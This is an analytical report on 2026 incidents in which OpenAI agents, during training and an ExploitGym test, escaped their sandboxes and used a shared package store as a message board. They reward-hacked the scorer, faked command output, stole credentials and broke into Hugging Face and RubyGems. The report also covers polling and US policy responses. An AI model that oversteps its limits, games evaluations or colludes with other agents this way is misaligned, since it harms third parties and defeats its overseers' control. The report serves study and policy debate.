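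A commenter under the post doubted that agents would keep working in steps people could follow. They expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments, rewarding the final result, and thought this was one of the worst ways to build something people could check. Christiano replied that such training would probably make little difference to performance.

The commenter's forecast has held up better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI companies had "really started scaling" training that rewards outcomes. Step-by-step reasoning became important, as Christiano expected, and in the Princeton study the models that use it were generally more reliable. But it developed alongside the outcome-based training he had hoped would stay marginal.

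In 2023 Christiano also thought agents could become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking. He reasoned that an agent guided at each step by what a person would approve of has no numerical target to game. By July 2026 companies were using agents for real work, and every model the British institute tested had cheated. In one run, on a task the institute had set up wrongly and nobody could have solved, a model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert, but did no damage. Christiano did not define "serious", so someone could defend his prediction by calling all this minor, but that is hard to maintain after the Hugging Face break-in.

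Christiano's point about policy still holds even though the prediction failed, because a capable agent can alarm a government whether or not it cheats. But there is now less assurance that better agents would be safe. Engineers can make an agent more reliable by limiting its permissions, having it check its work and sending doubtful cases to a person, which fits Christiano's argument well. They can also reward the agent whenever it completes a task. Unless the reward also depends on how the agent completed the task, this may teach it to make fewer mistakes but take more forbidden shortcuts.

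## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents had broken in during a test. Unlike Cruise's car and Replit's agent, which had done their jobs badly, OpenAI's agents were highly skilled, and used that skill against a company that had no part in the test.

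### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traced the incident back to training. On 8 May an agent in a training run received a task that was unintentionally impossible, because it required online files for a spreadsheet and OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal store of software packages, one of the few tools it had. Four days later another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, until agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were using the store as a message board. By 26 May some of them had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

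OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July the leaders responsible for security incidents still did not understand what the message board meant.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the store to talk to each other. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. Agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before.
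- On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Staff found signs of the takeover, rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board, and let the tests resume on 7 July.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known security flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, each in its own sandbox. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. By 8 July some agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed publicly and shared them with the others. On 11 July agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator access across several groups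 of machines.

By then the agents had ignored their isolation from the internet and each other, and the instruction to attack only the program in their task. Researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research studied the records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

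The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), they also reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the test material. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to any software it had shipped.

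Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company locked the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. A large share of the agents' runs had already ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

OpenAI still did not know that it was responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network prompted an investigation. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and in that time agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled, and the two companies realised they were investigating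 the same attack.

### How the account changed

OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July. Some of it was incomplete, and some was misleading.

| | OpenAI on 21 July | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A cybersecurity test | The break-in happened in a test, but similar behaviour had appeared in training since May |
| Motive | Getting the test's answers | Mostly finding out how the test was scored |
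| Who noticed | OpenAI's security team found the activity internally | Hugging Face stopped the attack six days before OpenAI's alert |
| Main model | A "pre-release model" | A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release |
| Other companies affected | None mentioned | Agents had used accounts on four other services |

OpenAI corrected the description of the model and added the other accounts on 28 July. Fortune (2026) had reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details from OpenAI, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called for "radical transparency".

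In early August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI's executives explained for the first time that the behaviour went back to training in May, according to Fortune (2026). This is why some accounts describe a test and others a training run. The first statement was right that the July break-in happened in a test, but it left out the previous two months. Those months matter because the research model was still in training while the first message board was open, so it could have learned some of its July behaviour there.

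The claim that OpenAI's own team discovered the activity is harder to defend. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face wrote about it. OpenAI's later timeline is largely consistent with that report. OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alarm without outside help, but the alarm came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned different activity.

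### Why they did it

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not find a legitimate solution looked for a way to cheat.

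They found one within hours, by working out how the test generates its flags. They could have submitted forged flags and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the solver used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents spent days trying to fool something that wasn't there, and attacked Hugging Face largely for clues about how it worked. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that none of this improved their scores.

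Hugging Face had given a different motive, saying in a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. This was true of some agents. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour: 97 mentioned learning about or reaching the scorer, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

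Whichever motive was stronger, this was reward hacking, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. It got its reward, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

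Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, so the wish for a better score does not fully explain their behavior. One agent ended its run early, with a large budget left, after others urged it to so that they could learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI suspects that this cooperation came from exercises in which it had trained agents to work together. Agents also took instructions from each other too readily. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not allow it. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead.

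Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Their reasoning is better evidence than the Replit agent's confession because they wrote it while deciding what to do. A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered alerting a person, but none that tried to do so.

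About 7 per cent of the agents whose records the investigators examined had also faked the output of some of their own commands, as small tests of a way to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found little sign that agents wanted to deceive people. But the records were far too long for anyone to read, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. That model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

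### Would a more reliable agent have stayed out?

"Unreliable" is a poor description of these agents, because they did well by some of the standards that Rabanser and colleagues set out. They were consistent, in that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. They were also robust, because they found a way round a blocked internet connection. But they failed on safety, because they broke explicit limits.

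The agents also made ordinary mistakes: they overwrote each other's work, and they were wrong about the scorer. The mistake about the scorer made their misconduct visible. If they had been right, they could have submitted the forged flags on the first day and stopped. They would not have broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have recorded excellent test results without noticing the cheating.

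Other kinds of work could have prevented the break-in:

- **Checking the tasks.** Most of the trouble came from tasks that no model had solved. Removing the impossible ones would have taken away much of the reason to cheat.
- **Training agents to stop.** Many agents had concluded that their task was impossible, but they carried on. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely.
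- **Using the customer safeguards.** OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. It found that the tendency to attack outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold.
- **Watching the agents' reasoning.** OpenAI monitored many training runs this way, but not these tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It improved them with this incident in mind, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one. Somebody must also act on the alert, which the staff on call did not do on 27 June.

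Research that only reduced blunders would not have removed this warning, and might have made the agents better at breaking in. Training them to stop would have removed both the warning and some of the danger. If monitoring had let OpenAI catch the agents on 10 July, the models would have been just as willing to attack, but perhaps only OpenAI would have known.

### A clear story with several morals

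As a warning about loss of control, the incident had much that the Replit deletion lacked. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, they got past barriers that engineers had built to contain them, and a more capable model would probably have gone further. The story was also simple enough that the headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, conveyed most of it. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, but there were no reports of injuries.

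OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It paused reinforcement learning, the training that rewards a model for results, on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Few earlier failures had led a developer to give up so much, although the pause was voluntary and OpenAI could end it.

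In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". When a company admits its product is dangerously good at hacking, it also advertises that product. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

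When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) therefore advises companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Delangue later called for "broad access to AI for every defender", and OpenAI also recommended using more AI in defence. This is sensible advice for a security team, but it is also what Yudkowsky and Soares feared would happen, because a failure of AI became a reason to use more of it.

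### Who had to speak up

The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face announced it before anyone knew who was responsible. OpenAI then had good reason to come forward, because the name of one of its servers had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation and Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement (the FBI, according to The Decoder).

The outside investigation also depended on OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and praised the company's openness, but OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded the earlier training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the quality of the company's response. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that while editing they had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators.

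On 30 July Anthropic disclosed separate incidents in which its own agents had got into other organisations' systems. The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had also happened during testing.

The Standard's main story was about an attack on RubyGems, which distributes software written in the programming language Ruby. People had known about the attack for months without knowing its cause. On 11 and 12 May somebody uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, and its staff closed it to new users for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was behind the attack.

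On 11 September three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the agents had also retrieved 49 of the same files as a group of OpenAI agents that had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, apparently during a training run, and said their tasks were benign. Much of what they fetched was public information from British local councils. But the researchers found that agents had also tried to steal users' credentials through an unknown flaw. RubyGems found no evidence that they succeeded, and could not itself establish that AI agents had made the packages.

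These incidents all happened during training or testing, when the developer may be the only one who can connect an attack to its agents. The Cruise crash happened in a passenger service and the Replit deletion affected a paying customer, so somebody outside the company was there to notice. OpenAI was slow to connect the attacks to its agents. Its August report gave 26 May as the date of the earliest confirmed file that its agents had written to an outside platform, but the uploads to RubyGems had happened two weeks earlier.

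The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community it was responsible for the attack. If so, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) offers two possible explanations: either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face break-in, or it found the attack and kept quiet. Either way, for four months people who wanted a warning about AI agents mistook this one for an ordinary spam attack.

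## What the 2026 incidents did to American public opinion

American poll results hardly changed on most questions after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Large majorities wanted AI regulation in the first half of the year, and majorities of about the same size wanted it in the autumn. The polls therefore offer little evidence that visible failures build support for rules, though they would probably have missed a modest effect.

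### What people already wanted

On 20 July, one day before OpenAI's statement, the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 80 per cent of Americans, including 85 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans, favoured a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. It also reported that 77 per cent favoured an international treaty on large-scale AI. The programme, at the University of Maryland, interviewed 2,509 adults nationally in February. It explains each proposal to respondents before asking their opinion, so its figures may differ from those of a poll that gives no explanation.

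Ordinary polls found much the same. In a June survey of 1,690 adults by the polling company Verasight (2026), 81 per cent supported letting the federal government block the release of any AI system it considered risky. With support that high, even a very alarming event could add only a few points.

The best baseline comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which asked largely the same people the same questions twice in 2026. In February and March, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the second round, from 16 June to 19 July, 68 per cent said so, a difference that could be due to chance. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the second round ended, but about half of the round's 1,320 respondents had answered by the end of June.

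### The same questions, asked again

A few pollsters asked a question in the same or nearly the same words before and after the disclosure.

| Question | Pollster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Would you oppose an AI data centre in your community? | Quinnipiac University Poll | 65% (March 2026) | 72% (September 2026) |
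| Could AI get out of control and threaten the future of humankind? | Reuters/Ipsos | About the same as after (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) |
| Should the government avoid using AI to choose the target of a military strike? | Reuters/Ipsos | 49% (August 2025) | 57% (October 2026) |

The margin of error on a change between two polls is larger than the margin on either poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,397 adults in March, with a margin of 3.3 points, and the September poll covered 1,202, with a margin of 3.5. The margin on the change is the square root of 3.3² + 3.5², or about 4.8 points. The two-point fall in the share expecting more harm than good is well within that margin, but the seven-point rise in opposition to data centres is outside it.

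The October Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by CNA, covered 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters. The share of voters who thought AI could get out of control had barely changed in 14 months, a period that included every agent break-in disclosed in 2026. Opposition to letting AI pick military targets rose by eight points over the same period, so these polls could detect a large change in opinion.

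A third Reuters/Ipsos result looks more favourable to the warning-shot argument. In a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent thought AI was making society worse. In August the figure had been 36 per cent, and none of the pollster's earlier readings, which go back to March, was as high as September's. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives the September poll's margin of error as 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points, which is larger than the 3-point rise, so the rise may be noise. The August poll also came after OpenAI's disclosure, so any real rise since then is better evidence of the effect of September's news, which included the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, than of the effect of the disclosure.

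Polls by different organisations are harder to compare, but they also suggest that opinion was stable. In early summer, 68 per cent of Annenberg's respondents wanted more regulation. In October, two-thirds of the 2,545 adults in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll said the government was not doing enough, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In both polls, 22 per cent were content with the current amount of regulation.

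Views on the speed of AI development followed a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent in February. YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in early May. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64 per cent from an AP-NORC poll. Differences in wording and method could easily account for a gap of seven or eight points, so the drop from YouGov's figure to AP-NORC's does not show that the incidents calmed people down.

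### A trend that started earlier

Americans turned against AI, but much of the change came before the break-in. In April 2025 Quinnipiac found that 44 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026, two months before the first agent incident that OpenAI has traced, the figure was 55 per cent.

According to Gallup (2026), the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36 per cent in 2025 to 47 per cent in 2026. An annual survey can't separate the effect of July's events from that of the rest of the year, but a Pew survey from late June had already found young people's concern rising (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

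The fear of extinction has a similar history. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned about this in 2026, up from 42 per cent in 2023. Among conservatives the figure went from 45 to 44 per cent. Overall concern had also risen between two polls in 2025 (YouGov 2025), so it was already increasing before the incidents.

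In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, as did 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. The incidents may have sped up the rise in concern. To show that, a pollster would need to have asked the same questions several times before July and several times after, and most asked theirs once or twice a year.

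### Belief, intensity and salience

Most of these questions measure belief, meaning what people think is true or which policy they favour. Intensity is how strongly they hold the belief, and salience is how much the issue affects their vote. The three can change separately. A visible failure might matter without changing anyone's position if it led people who mildly favoured regulation to demand it.

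Many voters already felt strongly about AI regulation before the incidents. In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 40 per cent of 1,002 registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent, and another 37 per cent called it very urgent. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 per cent thought it very important to establish guardrails, while 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These questions differ too much to show whether feelings grew stronger.

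Questions about importance are a poor guide to priorities, because people can call everything important. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation, but 69 per cent agreed that staying ahead of China was important. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose in September, 73 per cent preferred safe and responsible development to staying ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent preferred staying ahead.

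None of this shows that people would base their votes on AI. AI became a campaign issue before the November elections, but Claims Journal attributes this to data centres and the fear of job losses. In the ABC poll, 49 per cent of voters trusted neither party to handle AI, which makes the issue unlikely to decide their votes.

In the ABC poll, 73 per cent of respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, more than for any other danger the poll asked about. By comparison, 65 per cent saw a high risk that many jobs would be lost, and only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. The summer's news may well have contributed to the fear of hacking, but there is no earlier result to compare it with.

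Someone can fear hacking without fearing loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) drew on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, two months after the break-in. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but a larger share worried that people would misuse it. They wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

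### Other things people were worried about

Even if support for regulation had jumped in August, several other causes would have been competing for the credit.

Jobs were the most widespread worry. In March, 70 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. In October, 84 per cent of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was a threat to American workers, while 60 per cent said the same about illegal immigration.

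Opposition to data centres is the clearest case of a large change in opinion with a cause other than the incidents. Annenberg found that local opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent between its two rounds, and the second round ended before OpenAI's disclosure. Quinnipiac's March and September readings alone could suggest that the break-in caused part of the increase. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 per cent of opponents cited electricity costs and 64 per cent cited water use, neither of which has to do with agents.

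In the second round of Annenberg's survey, 61 per cent of parents expected AI to harm children's safety online over the next ten years.

In early September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned, saying that AI could be on course to wipe out humanity. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll later that month, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed news of these calls.

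The incidents influenced some of these causes. Claims Journal reports that fears raised by the break-ins led Anthropic's Dario Amodei to promise to slow the development of the most advanced models. A voter who then became worried because Amodei was worried would have been affected by the break-ins, possibly without ever having heard of them. A poll would record that voter's worry without showing that the break-ins had contributed to it.

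Partisan differences could also have hidden an effect on public opinion. President Trump opposed slowing AI down and called the warnings a "hoax". At the end of May, 66 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The two pollsters used different wording, so the drop among Republicans may not be real. If it is, Democrats and Republicans may have drawn opposite conclusions from the summer's incidents, leaving the national average unchanged.

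### Trust as a link between failures and regulation

A failure could build support for regulation by reducing people's trust in AI. Using a 2023 survey, Bullock and colleagues (2025) found that people who trust AI more are less supportive of regulating it. This fits the argument that making agents more reliable could weaken support for regulation, since people would probably trust reliable agents more than ones that delete databases.

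But a survey that compares different people at one time cannot show what happens when one person's trust falls. Somebody who dislikes government rules in general may trust the technology for that reason. Americans also had little trust left to lose by 2026. In March, 76 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. In September, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

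Annenberg's figures suggest that the link between attitudes to AI and support for regulation is fairly weak. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 per cent expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. The gap on regulation was smaller, with 71 per cent of non-users and 63 per cent of heavy users thinking the government had done too little to regulate AI. If better agents turned many sceptics into contented users, support for regulation might fall by a few points, but a majority would probably still favour it.

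### Telling people about the break-in

The most direct evidence on how the Hugging Face case affects people comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28–29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message to show their reaction to each part.

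The message that worked best began with problems people already knew, such as job losses, data centres and harm to children. It then described the Hugging Face break-in as an emerging problem, went on to possible catastrophes, and ended with specific rules, including government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch".

The July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies and have warned about the risks, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They compared it to *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, much as people had understood Three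 Mile Island through *The China Syndrome*.

This supports Elmore's view that a shocking event needs somebody to explain it. It also shows that the event had limited reach on its own, since most of the people in the room had still not heard the public warning weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

The focus groups are weaker evidence that the break-in builds support for regulation. In the July round, participants already backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The story made a future danger more plausible to them, but they had other reasons for wanting the rules. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. No comparison group heard the new script without the Hugging Face story, so some of the improvement may have come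 from those changes.

### What a proper experiment would look like

A researcher could answer part of this question by randomly assigning a large national sample to read one of four short news stories: one about the Hugging Face break-in, one about an agent's blunder such as the Replit deletion, one about job losses, and one unrelated to AI. Everyone would then answer the same questions on regulation, including some that forced a choice between safety and other goals. Because the stories were assigned at random, any difference between the groups beyond sampling error would come from the stories.

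Comparing the first two groups would also show whether an unauthorised action alarms people more than a mistake does. The researcher should repeat the questions a month later, since a reaction that fades within days is of little use to a legislator. No such experiment on the 2026 incidents appears to have been published.

Detecting the break-in's effect on public opinion with polls would require many participants. If a fifth of adults heard about the break-in and one in ten of those changed their minds in favour of a rule, national support would rise by two points. On an evenly divided question, two ordinary polls would each need nearly 10,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. An experiment can use fewer people because everyone in one group reads the story, but for the same reason it would overstate the real news's effect on a public that had mostly missed it.

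Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey that could help measure the incidents' real effect on opinion, because it interviewed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August and OpenAI made its statement on 21 July. Researchers could compare people who answered the same questions before and after the statement. The two groups would have answered only days apart, leaving little time for job fears or electricity bills to change. Researchers would have to check that the groups were otherwise alike, since people who answer a survey late often differ from those who answer at once. The comparison would also miss anyone who changed their mind in September, after the executives and the resigning researcher had given their interpretations of the summer's events.

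## What the United States government did after the 2026 incidents

By early December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Congress had passed no law in response, and no federal agency appears to have issued a binding rule on AI agents. But members of Congress had introduced bills and questioned witnesses, six technology companies had signed a safety pledge at the White House, and President Trump had set up a task force.

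| Date (2026) | Response | Kind | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | In a House committee |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Proposal | In a House committee, while one sponsor rewrites it |
| 10 September | Senator Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | Inquiry | A hearing followed on 30 September |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposal | Introduced in both houses |
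| 29 September | White House accord on AI safety | Voluntary measure | In effect, with no legal penalties |
| 29 September | Lawsuit over the break-in | Legal action | OpenAI is fighting it |
| 30 September | Senate hearing on "rogue AI" | Statements | Ended without agreement |
| 1 October | AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposal | Still a proposal |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Task force | Report due around 1 February 2027 |
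| October | The task force's warning on disclosing incidents | Statement | No penalties named |

In June 2026, before anyone had announced the break-in, the government imposed a binding measure on an AI developer. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and get the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everybody off. The department lifted the controls later that month. Officials reacted more firmly to a weakness that researchers had found on purpose than to an actual break-in, probably because they had an export law they could use.

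### Bills that were already written

The two main House bills appeared two days after OpenAI's statement, but their sponsors had started work earlier. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Every page of the draft is dated 13 July, 1:07 p.m. Hugging Face locked the agents out that same day and told the public three days later. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) also notes this sequence.

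The FRONTIER Act dates back even further, to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They later split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject.

Another member of Congress had already introduced an *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed in September 2025 that the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for the likelihood of dangerous incidents, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

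The break-in gave politicians a new argument for bills they had already written, much as the Elixir poisonings did in 1937. Obernolte and Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI made its statement, so they had almost certainly planned to introduce the bill anyway. Lieu and Moran also had a draft ready, though they might have waited longer without the break-in.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the kill switch bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The dates also rule this out, though the bill's sponsors certainly used the incident to promote it.

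### What a kill switch would have done in July

Under Lieu and Moran's bill, a developer would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. The department could then order the developer to restrict the model or turn it off. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year.

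Covered incidents include an AI system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. OpenAI's agents arguably did at least one of these things, since nobody intended them to attack another company.

But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking an AI system in a controlled environment to find its faults. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the agents left the controlled environment when they reached Hugging Face's servers. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so officials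 or a court would have to decide what it means.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a press release, presents the bill as a response to the break-in, but the bill may not apply to the incident.

Even without the exclusion, a kill switch would probably not have stopped the agents. OpenAI could already shut its tests down, but its staff didn't know about the attack.

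The bill's reporting duty might have been more useful. A team at OpenAI saw unauthorised internet access in late May. If that had counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the government by about mid-June, nearly a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The public would not have seen the report, because the bill exempts nonpublic information in such reports from freedom of information laws. To act on the report, the department would also have had to recognise a danger that OpenAI's own security leaders had not yet understood.

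Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a federal kill switch was more likely to be misused than to stop a break-in. He also expected companies to meet only the government's minimum, "as opposed to competing on safety".

### What auditors might have found

The FRONTIER Act puts more weight on finding problems beforehand. It applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). These developers would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work. The government would license these organisations and could revoke their licences for poor work.

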